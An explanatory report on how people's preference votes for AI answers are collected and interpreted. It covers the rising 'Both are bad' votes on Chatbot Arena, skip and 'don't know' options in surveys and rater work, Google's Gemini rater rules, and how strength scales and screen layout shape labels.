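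During 2024, about 14 in every 100 votes on a typical pair moved from picking a winner to "Both are bad", but the stronger model kept winning two-thirds of the decisive votes (last row). For that share to hold, about nine of those 14 must have been votes for the stronger model and five for the weaker one. The people who rejected both answers would therefore have favoured the stronger model about as often as everyone else did, but the site didn't record their preference.

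Some of these findings are more certain than others. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models, and did not level off until December 2023. The finding about ties is also imprecise. If "Both are bad" had taken votes from ties and decisive votes in proportion to their shares, ties would have fallen by about 0.4 points a month, which is within the margin of error.

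Few model pairs lasted the whole period. Voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and half of the votes were on pairs that the site tested for about two months or less. The long-term trend therefore combines many short, overlapping trends. Among pairs that lasted at least six months, the rise was smaller, at 1.10 points a month.

### Returning voters and newcomers

The trend could have come from a change in who was voting, for example if enthusiasts joined first and sceptics later. Chen and colleagues tested this by following 24,508 voters who appeared in the log over at least a month. Among them, "Both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month. When the researchers compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30 points a month, though this estimate is based on only 11,642 votes.

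New voters also became harsher over time. Among voters' first recorded votes, the share choosing "Both are bad" rose by 1.25 points per month. Newcomers may have had higher standards after using better AI elsewhere.

However, the log identifies voters by a code based on their internet address. Several people in an office may therefore share one code, and someone who has voted for months will look like a newcomer if their address changes.

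It is also unclear how better AI would raise people's standards. Seeing a strong model in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next. The arrival of a new top-rated model had no consistent effect either. "Both are bad" votes fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo took the lead, then rose by 5.0 points a month later when GPT-4o appeared. Chen and colleagues think standards adapt slowly to everything people have experienced. But the average quality of models on the site rose almost in a straight line, so its effect can't be distinguished from that of anything else that grew steadily over those months.

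### Prompts, servers and page updates

Harder questions would also lead to more rejections. The log contains no prompt text, but it records language, length and tags for difficulty, code and mathematics. Adjusting for these reduced the trend only slightly, to 1.57 points a month. For easy English prompts in conversations with a single question, it was 1.30 points. On prompts that many people had used, the estimate was 1.61 points but not statistically significant. That test came closest to holding the questions fixed, but it had few votes.

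Companies can also change how they run a fixed model, for example by giving it new hidden instructions or a limit on answer length. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in answer lengths. Among pairs of models whose answers stayed about the same length, "Both are bad" votes still rose by 1.16 points a month. They rose by 1.41 points for dated model versions from OpenAI and Anthropic, and by 2.12 points for models with published weights.

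The remaining possible explanation for the rise is that the page itself changed. Its programmers updated the code 56 times during the study, including eleven major updates that altered at least 50 lines each. The researchers measured how much the share of "Both are bad" votes changed at each major update, then did the same for 36 placebo dates away from any major update. The average change, up or down, was 1.6 points in both cases. Only two of the eleven changes at major updates were statistically significant, and both were decreases. Between updates, the share still rose by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on which updates the researchers counted.

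The largest jump came in the last week of the log, when "Both are bad" rose by 8.7 points, traffic grew by almost a third, and the site added a new version of ChatGPT. Without that week, the trend is 1.56 points a month. Together, these tests make it unlikely that page updates or changes to the models caused most of the rise. A gradual change in people's questions is harder to rule out, because the tags may miss much of what makes a prompt difficult.

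### What the study can say about wording

None of this tests whether another label would have produced different votes, because nobody randomly assigned visitors to different buttons. The update descriptions, such as "UI and model change", don't show whether any update changed the words on the buttons or in the rules. Most of the estimated jumps were also too imprecise to detect an effect of one or two points.

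Chatbot Arena added the "Both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, five days after the log begins. Chen and colleagues start their analysis on 1 May because the button did not exist when the log began. Comparing the earlier votes with later ones might show whether the button mainly took votes from "Tie" or from the two answers. But the log has only about 4,100 battles from before May, so the comparison would be rough, and it would show the effect of adding a button rather than rewording one.

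"Both are bad" votes could also have risen because voters gradually became more willing to ignore the instruction to vote for the better answer, even if their standards and their reading stayed the same. The threshold model leaves this out because it assumes that a voter who finds both answers unacceptable always clicks "Both are bad", though in practice some will follow the instruction. Regular users might learn to ignore it, since in the same month, votes by people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be "Both are bad". This explanation is less natural for newcomers, but the log isn't enough to rule it out.

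A site could test this by asking voters, for every pair, both which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable. Chen and colleagues recommend this design because it records both verdicts. Voters would no longer have to choose which one to report.

### Correcting the drift with unchanged models

"Both are bad" votes from different months can still be compared if the data includes pairs that haven't changed. Suppose voters choose "both are bad" for 15% of the pairs that include a certain model in January and 22% in June. If the rate for unchanged pairs without that model also rose by six points, only one point of the seven-point increase needs an explanation specific to that model.

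For each of 18 frequently judged models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly changes using only pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted them from the votes on pairs that did. Before the correction, "Both are bad" rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was significant for 17 of the 18 models. Afterwards the average rise was 0.19 points a month, with only three models still showing a significant rise and one showing a significant fall.

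The correction removes a shared change whatever its cause, including everyone asking harder questions, so its success doesn't prove that voters became pickier. To rule out changes in the prompts and answers, a site could show people the same saved ones at regular intervals.

Developers may sometimes want to keep the drift. If people now need more from AI, an answer that satisfied them in 2023 is less useful to them today, and a current measure of satisfaction should reflect that. Chen and colleagues suggest publishing corrected and uncorrected figures side by side. The danger for training data is pooling "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from different years as if they referred to one standard.

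### Do draws mean that two models are equal?

Ranking sites often treat a vote for neither answer like a draw in chess, which pulls the two players' ratings together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether this makes sense. They ran about 160,000 Arena battles from three datasets through four rating systems in chronological order. Each system predicted the result of a battle and then updated the ratings. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws.

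Ignoring draws improved the predictions of most of the systems by about 1–3% in relative terms, even though the systems still had to predict draws. For example, the accuracy of Elo, the chess rating system, on battles between search tools rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of battles at random did not help, so the improvement did not come simply from using fewer votes.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 queries from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two models' own ratings had almost no effect on the likelihood of a draw. The researchers concluded that draws depend mainly on the query, since any decent model can answer a very easy question and most will give the same answer to a factual one.

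Tang and colleagues almost certainly counted "Both are bad" votes as draws, along with ties. They describe only wins, losses and draws, and never mention "Both are bad", but draws made up 30–40% of each of their datasets, too many to be ties alone. In an earlier release of the search data, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, counted 20.5% ties and 11.4% "both bad" among battles with a single question. Only the sum, 31.9%, falls within that range. The log used by Chen and colleagues had 18.7% ties and 17.0% "Both are bad", a total of 35.7%.

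This matters because their explanation fits only the "tie" button. Easy questions should produce more ties because both models succeed, while hard questions should produce more "Both are bad" votes because both fail. If easy questions got 30% ties and 8% "Both are bad", and hard ones got 12% and 24%, the merged draw rates would be 38% and 36%, nearly the same even though difficulty strongly affected both kinds of vote. That might be why Tang and colleagues found no clear pattern above a difficulty of 0.

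Their result for very easy queries probably still holds, and may understate the rise in ties. In the data from Chen and colleagues, "Both are bad" made up 14.7% of votes on easy English prompts with a single question, compared with 17.2% for English prompts overall. If "both are bad" votes were also rarer on the easiest queries in the other study, ties alone must have risen by more than the merged figure suggests. The 1–3% improvement is harder to interpret because it could have come from ignoring ties, "both are bad" votes or both.

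For an unchanged pair of models, the combined share of "tie" and "Both are bad" votes rose by about 1.6 percentage points a month. A rating system that counts both as draws would gradually move the two models' ratings closer together, even if people who picked a winner still favoured the stronger model just as often.

Draws depend on the pair of models as well as the query. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that 44% of votes between two versions of the same model were draws, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Most comparisons between models with similarly close scores showed the same pattern, and pairs that used more similar wording drew more often. Two models can have equal ratings but write very differently, which may be why Tang and colleagues learned so little from closeness in rating.

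Those percentages also combine the two buttons, but Bakshi and colleagues separated them in another test. When voters picked a winner between two versions of a model, they favoured the better one more strongly than its Bradley–Terry score implied. Their votes matched a score gap 1.43 times as large as the actual one when the researchers counted only plain ties as draws, and 1.21 times as large when they also counted "Both are bad" votes.

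Plain "tie" votes do seem to reflect similarity between the answers. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to list the facts a good answer should contain, then scored each answer on how many it covered. They left out the "both bad" battles. When people voted for a tie, the difference between the two scores was most often close to zero.

Researchers who use Arena data handle "tie" and "both are bad" votes in different ways. *DIAL* (2026), a study of AI judges, discarded both, removing 814 ties and 1,494 "both bad" labels from 7,738 records. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) discarded "both bad" votes and counted a tie as half a win for each model. Chen and colleagues counted both as half a win for each model when they calculated the models' ratings.

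*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "both bad" votes as evidence of absolute quality. It adds an imaginary "bad" model with a score fixed at zero, so two low-scoring models are more likely to be voted "both bad". This keeps information that the other methods lose, but it assumes that "bad" means the same thing throughout the data. If voters became pickier, as Chen and colleagues argue, a model's score could move closer to zero without its answers getting worse.

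## Skip and "can't tell" options

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can close the page when a question baffles or upsets them. Paid raters have a queue to get through, so they need a way past comparisons they can't or won't judge, such as a skip button. A "can't tell" button does much the same, but the developer may read that response as an admission of ignorance.

Suppose three raters skip a question about the dose of a heart drug. One knows nothing about medicine. Another has a parent dying of heart failure and can't bear to read about it. The third could have checked the dose in ten minutes but wanted to finish early. All three skips look the same in the record, but each reason calls for a different fix. If most raters skip because they lack the knowledge, the developer needs doctors to rate these questions. If most find the subject distressing, it needs to warn raters and let them avoid it, and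 if most are saving effort, it needs to change how it pays or checks them.

### Answers from people with no opinion

Survey researchers first studied people who answered questions they should have declined. Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions up to three times. Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* reported that on a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

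Few respondents seemed to have changed their minds. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If opinions had shifted gradually, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor.

Converse's "black and white" model divides people into those with a fixed opinion and those who answer at random. If s is the share with a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. Setting this to 13/20 gives s = 0.30, so 70% of the answers to a typical question would be random. The model fitted one question almost perfectly, on whether government or private business should provide housing and electricity. It fitted the others less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who really had changed their minds.

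Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviewed the dispute that followed. Christopher Achen and others reanalysed the same interviews and blamed the questions, arguing that a person with steady views may waver between options when the wording is vague. Converse partly rebutted this by pointing out that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the question about it, so the wording was clear enough for those who cared. Smith thought both sides drew the line too sharply, and that people range from having no opinion through weak or confused ones to firm ones.

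People's answers are clearly unstable over time. Zaller and Feldman (1992) found that only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer six months apart, when about 30% would have done so by chance.

Comparing two chatbot answers is usually easier than giving an opinion on a policy one has never considered, but a rater with no medical knowledge who must choose between two drug doses faces much the same difficulty.

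### How many people take an offered way out

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran split-ballot experiments in the 1970s to test how offering a "don't know" option changes survey answers. An explicit option typically raised the share of people who said they had no opinion by 20 to 25 percentage points. They also asked about two proposed laws that hardly anybody would have heard of. About 30% of people gave an opinion, but 10% or fewer did when the question mentioned the possibility of having none. Smith reports a similar test from the 1978 General Social Survey, in which people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. "Don't know" answers rose from 4.7% to 22.4% when interviewers offered the option.

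The wording used to offer a "no opinion" option also matters. *"No opinion"-filters* (Hippler and Schwarz, 1988) describes a telephone survey of 336 adults in Mannheim about whether horror videos harm teenagers. When interviewers didn't offer the option, 3% said they had no opinion. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, 7% said no. When they asked whether people had "thought much about this issue", 25% said no.

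The interviewers then asked everyone who had opted out for an opinion anyway, and all of them gave one. Their answers don't look random, since only 3% chose "not at all harmful" and random picking among four options would give 25%. They were also less likely than everyone else to choose "very harmful" (29% compared with 56%). The group had only 35 people, so the percentages are rough.

Hippler and Schwarz suspected that a demanding opt-out question discourages people from answering. In an experiment with 320 American students, those who saw no opt-out question expected 1.9 follow-up questions on average. Those asked whether they had "thought enough" about the issue expected 7.4 and thought they would be harder. A button that reads "I lack the expertise to judge this" might similarly discourage raters who know enough to choose between two answers but wouldn't call themselves experts.

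Telling people they can skip a question isn't enough if the screen doesn't offer that as an answer. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans online about eight political issues. Everyone was told beforehand that they could skip any question, but only half saw a "don't know" option. Those without the option skipped 10 times in 19,240 answers, while those with it declined to answer 2,868 times, or 15%. The participants may have worried that blank answers would cost them their payment, though the researchers didn't test this. If a developer mentions skipping only in the instructions, a lack of skips doesn't show that its raters can judge everything.

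### No opinion or no effort?

In 2002, Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued that "don't know" options mostly give people an easy way to avoid thinking a question through. Using face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990, they found that the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving the quality of the rest. Many survey organisations now leave it out.

Whether they are right depends on what the people who decline would have answered. Suppose 100 raters see a screen with a "can't tell" button. Forty-nine choose A, 21 choose B and 30 click "can't tell". The developer then removes the button.

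| Why the 30 clicked "can't tell" | Their answers without the button | New total | Best-fitting score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had no opinion | 15 for A, 15 for B | 64 to 36 | 0.58 |
| They were saving effort | 21 for A, 9 for B | 70 to 30 | 0.85 |

With the button, the gap was also 0.85. If the 30 people who pressed it had no opinion, removing it pulls the result towards an even split. If they were saving effort and had the same preferences as everyone else, removing it leaves the result unchanged and gives the developer 100 labels instead of 70, so the button wasted money.

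The two explanations also imply different levels of consistency in the remaining answers. In Converse's figures, 30 people in 100 hold a fixed opinion and 70 answer at random, so 65% would take the same side twice. Suppose 25 people decline to answer. If all 25 come from the random group, 30 of the remaining 75 have a fixed opinion, and the share who take the same side twice rises to 70%. If the 25 are a cross-section of everyone, it stays at 65%. So even if Converse was right, a "don't know" option that attracts the usual number of people would improve consistency by only about five percentage points. Researchers running a small study could easily miss that and conclude that the option did nothing for quality.

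Elkjær and Wlezien tested the predictions about the balance of opinion. Among people who took a side, offering "don't know" moved support away from an even split by an average of one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The largest shift, on vaccine mandates, was three points. On these figures alone, Krosnick and colleagues seem to be right.

Offering a "don't know" option changed the results on some issues among people who knew little about politics, defined as those who answered at most one of five factual questions correctly. They split almost evenly on whether to keep the federal estate tax when they had to choose, but when they could answer "don't know", only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep it. Their answers also moved by 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill, while well-informed people's answers hardly moved on any of these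 issues. However, on three of the eight issues, poorly informed people's answers did not move as predicted.

People who had the option and still answered were also more confident, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. Satisficing doesn't obviously explain this difference. Elkjær and Wlezien conclude that each explanation holds for different people: many informed respondents skip the question to save effort, and many uninformed ones skip it because they have nothing to report.

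For AI developers, the estate tax question is probably the closest comparison to a specialist prompt. It drew by far the most "don't know" answers, 38.5%, and forcing people to answer had the largest effect there. On an everyday prompt that anyone can judge, a "can't tell" button may mainly reduce the number of labels collected.

### Google's new rule for Gemini raters

In December 2024, Google removed a skip option of this kind from the instructions for people who rate its Gemini models at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes both versions of the rule, which TechCrunch had uncovered. The old one told raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. The new one told them to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge",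 to rate the parts they understood, and to note that they lacked the knowledge.

Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reports that raters could still skip a task only if information such as the prompt or the response was completely missing, or if the task contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected in an internal message, "I thought the point of skipping was to increase accuracy". The contractor had assumed that skipped tasks went to someone who knew more.

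Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on matters besides content, such as style and format. It added that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work.

A rater who knows no cardiology can still judge style, such as whether an answer is badly organised or ignores half of the question. If raters score accuracy and style separately and can leave accuracy blank, the new rule collects valid judgments that the old one lost. But if they must also pick the better answer overall, raters who understand only the style will choose based on style.

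Google's other point makes the change less worrying for training, but if staff use the ratings to compare versions of a model, wrong ratings can still lead them to favour the wrong version. Staff could use the notes to set uninformed ratings aside, but Google didn't say in its statement what happens to the notes.

Nine months later, the *Guardian* published Varsha Bansal's interviews with ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist Bansal also interviewed, reprinted the article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One experienced rater said he got several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to handle. He had recently had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, though he said he had "no knowledge" of either. Google's defence doesn't cover this case, because he was judging accuracy, not style.

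GlobalLogic also had small groups of raters with highly specialised knowledge, and workers said that some of its hires had doctorates in physics. It could presumably have sent at least some of these questions to them.

### Skipping out of distaste

The new rule still let raters skip harmful content, for good reason. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer who rated Google's AI products, told the *Guardian* that she had at first seen violent and sexual material occasionally, but that it later became all she worked on. She said nobody had warned her about it or asked her to sign a consent form when she started. She described anxiety and panic attacks under the pressure of dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each.

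Letting raters skip upsetting material protects them but changes whose judgments the developer collects. Suppose 100 raters compare a graphic and a restrained account of a stabbing. Forty find graphic violence upsetting, and 36 of them prefer the restrained account. The other 60 prefer the graphic one by 36 to 24. Overall, the restrained account wins by 60 to 40. If 30 of the 40 sensitive raters skip the comparison and the remaining 10 prefer the restrained account in the same proportion, 9 to 1, the graphic account wins by 37 to 33, and the developer might conclude that people prefer graphic descriptions of violence.

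People may also decline to answer to hide a view. Adam Berinsky found in 2004 that a "don't know" option let people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers on subjects such as racial integration, which biased the results. A rater who prefers an insulting joke to a polite one might skip for the same reason, particularly if a supervisor can see each choice.

Forcing raters who skip upsetting content to answer would make the results more representative, but it would distress those raters. Letting them say once which kinds of content they don't want to see is kinder and probably more informative. The developer then knows who is missing from the results on violent prompts, and can ask a few of those raters shorter questions that don't require reading the material.

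### What a skip costs the rater

Whether raters skip, guess or look things up depends partly on which pays best. Suppose a rater earns $4 for each completed comparison, and an ordinary comparison takes 15 minutes. The rater then earns $16 an hour, the starting wage that the *Guardian* reported for GlobalLogic's general raters, although those workers earned an hourly wage. Suppose also that one prompt in five is beyond the rater's knowledge.

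| What the rater does with the hard prompt | Time for five prompts | Pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips it after 3 minutes, unpaid | 63 minutes | $16.00 | $15.24 |
| Guesses after 5 minutes | 65 minutes | $20.00 | $18.46 |
| Looks it up for 30 minutes | 90 minutes | $20.00 | $13.33 |
| Skips it after 3 minutes for 80 cents | 63 minutes | $16.80 | $16.00 |

When skips are unpaid, guessing earns the rater 21% more per hour than skipping and 38% more than looking the answer up. Paying the full $4 for a skip would be worse, since a rater who skipped everything could make $80 an hour. Paying the usual hourly rate for the three minutes a skip takes removes the penalty for an honest skip, but guessing still pays better. The developer also needs a way to catch guesses, such as mixing in specialist prompts for which it already knows the better answer.

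Raters paid by the hour don't directly lose pay when they skip a task, but a quota still penalizes skipping if only completed tasks count. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, another GlobalLogic worker, said that a supervisor had told her to "just get the numbers done". A rater elsewhere in the company saw her limit fall from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate responses of about 500 words each. If the rules also forbid skipping, a rater who can't check a response in that time has to guess.

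Checking raters against each other may not expose the guesses. GlobalLogic gave the same tasks to several raters and held meetings when they disagreed, but one worker said the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. Two raters who know nothing about astrophysics can also both pick an answer because it sounds more confident.

### When a fifth of prompts need an expert

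A larger invented example shows what a developer gains and loses by allowing skips. The developer collects one label for each of 1,000 comparisons, 200 of which need specialist expertise. Each of those 200 pairs a correct but plain answer with a fluent one that contains a serious mistake. For any given specialist prompt, one rater in ten has the right expertise. Raters are right 90% of the time on ordinary prompts, as are experts on prompts in their specialty.

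The 800 ordinary comparisons produce 720 correct labels and 80 wrong ones regardless of the skipping rule. The results for the specialist comparisons depend on what the 180 non-experts do.

| What non-experts do | Specialist labels | Correct | Wrong | Score gap in favour of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 200 | 108 | 92 | 0.16 |
| Choose the fluent answer 70% of the time | 200 | 72 | 128 | −0.58 |
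| All skip | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2.20 |
| 150 skip; 30 answer, choosing the fluent answer 70% of the time | 50 | 27 | 23 | 0.16 |

Random guesses add noise but no information. Correct labels lead wrong ones by 16 on average whether the non-experts guess or skip, because the guesses tend to cancel out. But chance would typically move that lead by about 14 votes if everyone answers, and by fewer than 3 if only the experts do. When the non-experts guess, the developer pays for 180 labels that make the result much less certain.

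Guesses that favor fluent answers are worse because they reverse the gap. Collecting more labels from the same people will only increase the reward model's confidence in the mistake.

Skipping also has a drawback, because it removes most of the labels on specialist prompts. Their share of the labels falls from 20% to 2.4%, and 180 specialist prompts have no label at all. The 20 good labels that remain could be enough if the reward model could learn the same lesson about accuracy and fluency from every specialist prompt, but they would be far too few if it had to learn what a good answer looks like in cardiology, tax law and astrophysics separately. In that case, it would have to score most specialist answers using what it had learned from ordinary ones.

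How well a skip option works depends on how well raters can judge what they don't know. The last row of the table may be the most realistic. If just one non-expert in six doesn't realise how little they know, the accuracy of the specialist labels falls from 90% to 54%, the same as when everybody guesses at random.

Non-experts with some relevant knowledge can still provide useful labels. If they are right 60% of the time, the 180 labels contain 108 correct answers and 72 wrong ones. A developer with no other labels for those prompts could reasonably use them, preferably with less weight than an expert's label.

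### Reasons, specialists and confidence ratings

Developers can respond in at least three ways when raters can't or won't judge. They can ask for a reason with each skip, send specialist prompts to specialists, or make everyone choose but record how confident they are. Each option handles the three kinds of skipping differently.

| Remedy | Rater lacks knowledge | Rater finds the content distressing | Rater wants to save effort |
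|---|---|---|---|
| Skip with a reason | Can name the missing subject | Can leave without judging | Will probably give a respectable reason |
| Send prompts to specialists | Seldom sees the prompt | Benefits only if topics are optional | Can still rush |
| Confidence rating | Can mark the choice as a guess | Still has to read the content | Can click quickly and claim to be sure |

It is easy to ask raters why they skipped, and a short list of reasons would do: "I don't know enough about this subject", "I'd rather not read this" and "Something is missing". Few people will admit to saving effort, so the developer has to infer it from behaviour. A rater who claims ignorance after four seconds, or on an everyday question such as how to boil an egg, probably knows enough to answer. The extra click may also lead hurried raters to guess instead of skipping.

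Knowing why raters skipped a prompt doesn't supply the missing label. The developer could return skipped prompts to the general queue until an expert happens to open them, but if one rater in ten is an expert, each prompt will be skipped an average of nine times before it gets a label. For the 200 specialist prompts in the example, that is 1,800 skips. At three minutes each, they take 90 hours and cost $1,440 at $16 an hour, on top of $800 for the ratings.

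Specialists would need 50 hours to rate the same prompts, so sending the prompts straight to them is cheaper if they charge less than about $45 an hour. Many doctors and lawyers charge more, and a person or program has to sort the prompts first. Specialists may also prefer things that ordinary users don't, such as technical language that most patients wouldn't understand. A developer could ask a doctor whether a medical answer is accurate and ask other people whether it is clear.

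A confidence rating like PADMÉ's gives the developer a label for every prompt and a way to give guesses less weight, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for answers with no real preference behind them. But people tend to say they are sure. In Elkjær and Wlezien's survey, 79% of those who took a side on the estate tax said they were fairly or extremely sure of their answer, although 38.5% of people who could choose "don't know" chose it. Some people who would have chosen "don't know" seem to claim confidence when they don't have that option. The overconfident raters in the last example would do the same, and their labels would get full weight.

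When a queue mixes everyday and specialist prompts, it makes sense to separate the obvious specialist prompts first and offer a skip option with a reason on the rest. Confidence ratings are most useful when raters know something about the subject but not enough to be certain, because even their hesitant choices carry some information.

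## Strength scales, button order and screen layout

A confidence rating measures how sure a rater is, while a strength scale measures how much better the rater thinks one answer is. A rater may be certain of a small difference, such as one answer about a wine-stained jumper being slightly tidier, or only suspect a large one, such as one of two drug doses being dangerous. Many preference datasets record only strength, so a hesitant rater may click "slightly better" to express doubt rather than a small difference.

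### Scales with and without a midpoint

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes the predecessor of Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, which uses the same scale. The developers left out a "tie" button to discourage raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look more closely at small differences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offered a midpoint. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which proposes a way to train on such scales, also allows a rating of zero when raters find the answers about equal or are unsure.

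| Scale | Strengths on each side | Wording | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | 4 | Slight to strong preference | None |
| HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 | "Slightly better", "better", "much better" | None, but "Neither response is valid" is available |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 2 | "Slightly better", "much better" | "About the same" |
| Example in *Beyond Binary Preferences* | 4 | "Negligibly", "slightly", plain "better", "significantly" | Equal or unsure |

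In the memory study, people chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments (18%), "slightly better" in 47% and "much better" in about 35%. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 33% of pairs ended up as "slightly better" for one answer, 45% as "better" or "much better", and 22% at zero, although the screen had no button for zero.

The studies used different pairs of answers, so these figures don't show the effect of a midpoint. The memory researchers picked pairs with substantial differences, which should have made ties rarer. Even with the same buttons and instructions to the models, ties ranged from 10% to 21% depending on which model wrote the two answers.

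### How a near-tie becomes "slightly better"

The zeros in HelpSteer2-Preference come from averaging the three closest verdicts on each pair and rounding the result, as in HelpSteer3-Preference. The developers coded "slightly better" as −1 for the first answer and +1 for the second, coded stronger verdicts as ±2 and ±3, and dropped a pair if its three verdicts were more than two points apart. A pair whose raters favored different answers was therefore kept only if they had all chosen "slightly better". A zero based on three verdicts means that two raters slightly preferred one answer and the third slightly preferred the other.

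Leaving these pairs out of training removes some near-ties but not all. Suppose two answers are equally good, and each rater clicks "slightly better" for one of them at random. If three raters happen to agree, the pair enters the training data as a preference. Adding a fourth or fifth rater makes this more likely, because only the three closest ratings count.

| Raters per pair | Pair becomes "slightly better" | Pair averages to zero |
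|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% |

With five raters, at least three must pick the same option, so even pairs the raters consider tied get a preference label. If the screen had an "about the same" button and all the raters used it for these pairs, each pair would average to zero.

Wang and colleagues report that raters still preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, which they take as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences than scores. That may be true, but random clicks would have produced an apparent preference in at least a quarter of such pairs. The developers also removed outlying verdicts, disputed pairs and zeros, which raised the weighted kappa from 0.49 to 0.88 and made the raters look more united than they were.

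### What training does with strength

Developers can ignore strength, as Anthropic's did, or use it to decide how much a label counts. The HelpSteer2 researchers compared three versions of the Bradley–Terry loss. If d is the chosen answer's lead in score, σ(d) is the Bradley–Terry probability for that lead, and m is 1, 2 or 3 for the three strengths, the versions are:

- Plain: −ln σ(d)
- Margin: −ln σ(d − m), which demands a bigger lead for a stronger preference
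- Scaled: −m ln σ(d), which counts a "much better" label three times

If the reward model already puts the chosen answer 1 point ahead, the losses are as follows.

| Label | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| "Better" | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.63 |
| "Much better" | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer, the plain and margin versions both scored 91.5 and the scaled version scored 92.7. Preference strength therefore seems to carry some useful information, though the gain is small. HelpSteer3-Preference later dropped RewardBench because top scores had become too high to distinguish between good reward models and because formatting revealed the answers to some questions.

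Both strength-based versions assume that the steps on the scale are equal, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does by default. But raters choose words and may see a much larger step from "better" to "much better" than from "slightly better" to "better". If one vendor's raters say "better" where another's say "slightly better", as may have happened in HelpSteer3-Preference, the scaled loss gives the first vendor's labels twice the weight for the same opinion.

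The memory researchers instead discarded every "slightly better" label when they trained and tested their model, because people often reversed these judgments three days later. That left 291 of 821 pairs. The remaining labels were more consistent, but a model trained on them learns little about close calls.

Other researchers avoid verbal steps. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a slider from −1 to 1, and a method in which people sort items into tiers such as "good", "acceptable" and "dangerous" and then say how far apart the tiers are. They might say that the gap between acceptable and dangerous is twice the gap between good and acceptable. The second method uses people's judgments instead of assuming equal steps, though people may find such ratios hard to give.

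### Five versions of one labelling task

The tweet-labelling experiment in *Annotation Sensitivity* shows that layout can change labels and the models trained on them. In late 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to five versions of the task. Everyone read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, then labelled up to 50 tweets. In each version, three people labelled each of the 3,000 tweets.

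The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each version. They tested all the models on labels from the five versions combined. Balanced accuracy, in the last two columns, is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it.

| Version | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
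|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

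Version A, which the researchers suspect is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks, produced the fewest positive labels for both hate speech and offensive language. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on. That would fit the larger drop for offensive language, which was listed after hate speech (about seven points below version B, compared with three for hate speech). But seeing both labels together may also have made raters treat them as alternatives. The instructions partly encouraged this by defining offensive language as falling short of hate speech, although raters were also told that a tweet could contain both.

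The researchers couldn't separate these explanations and regretted not including a version of A with the labels reversed. Surveys suggest order alone has a modest effect. Pew Research Center (2019) found an average order effect of three percentage points in "select all that apply" questions across 21 of its surveys.

In versions D and E, raters went through the same tweets twice, and they used each label less often when it came second. Use of the offensive language label fell significantly, from 59.0% to 54.4%. The researchers suspected boredom or fatigue but hadn't tested for it. Fatigue is a less plausible explanation for the significant gap in hate speech between B and C, where raters answered both questions about one tweet before seeing the next.

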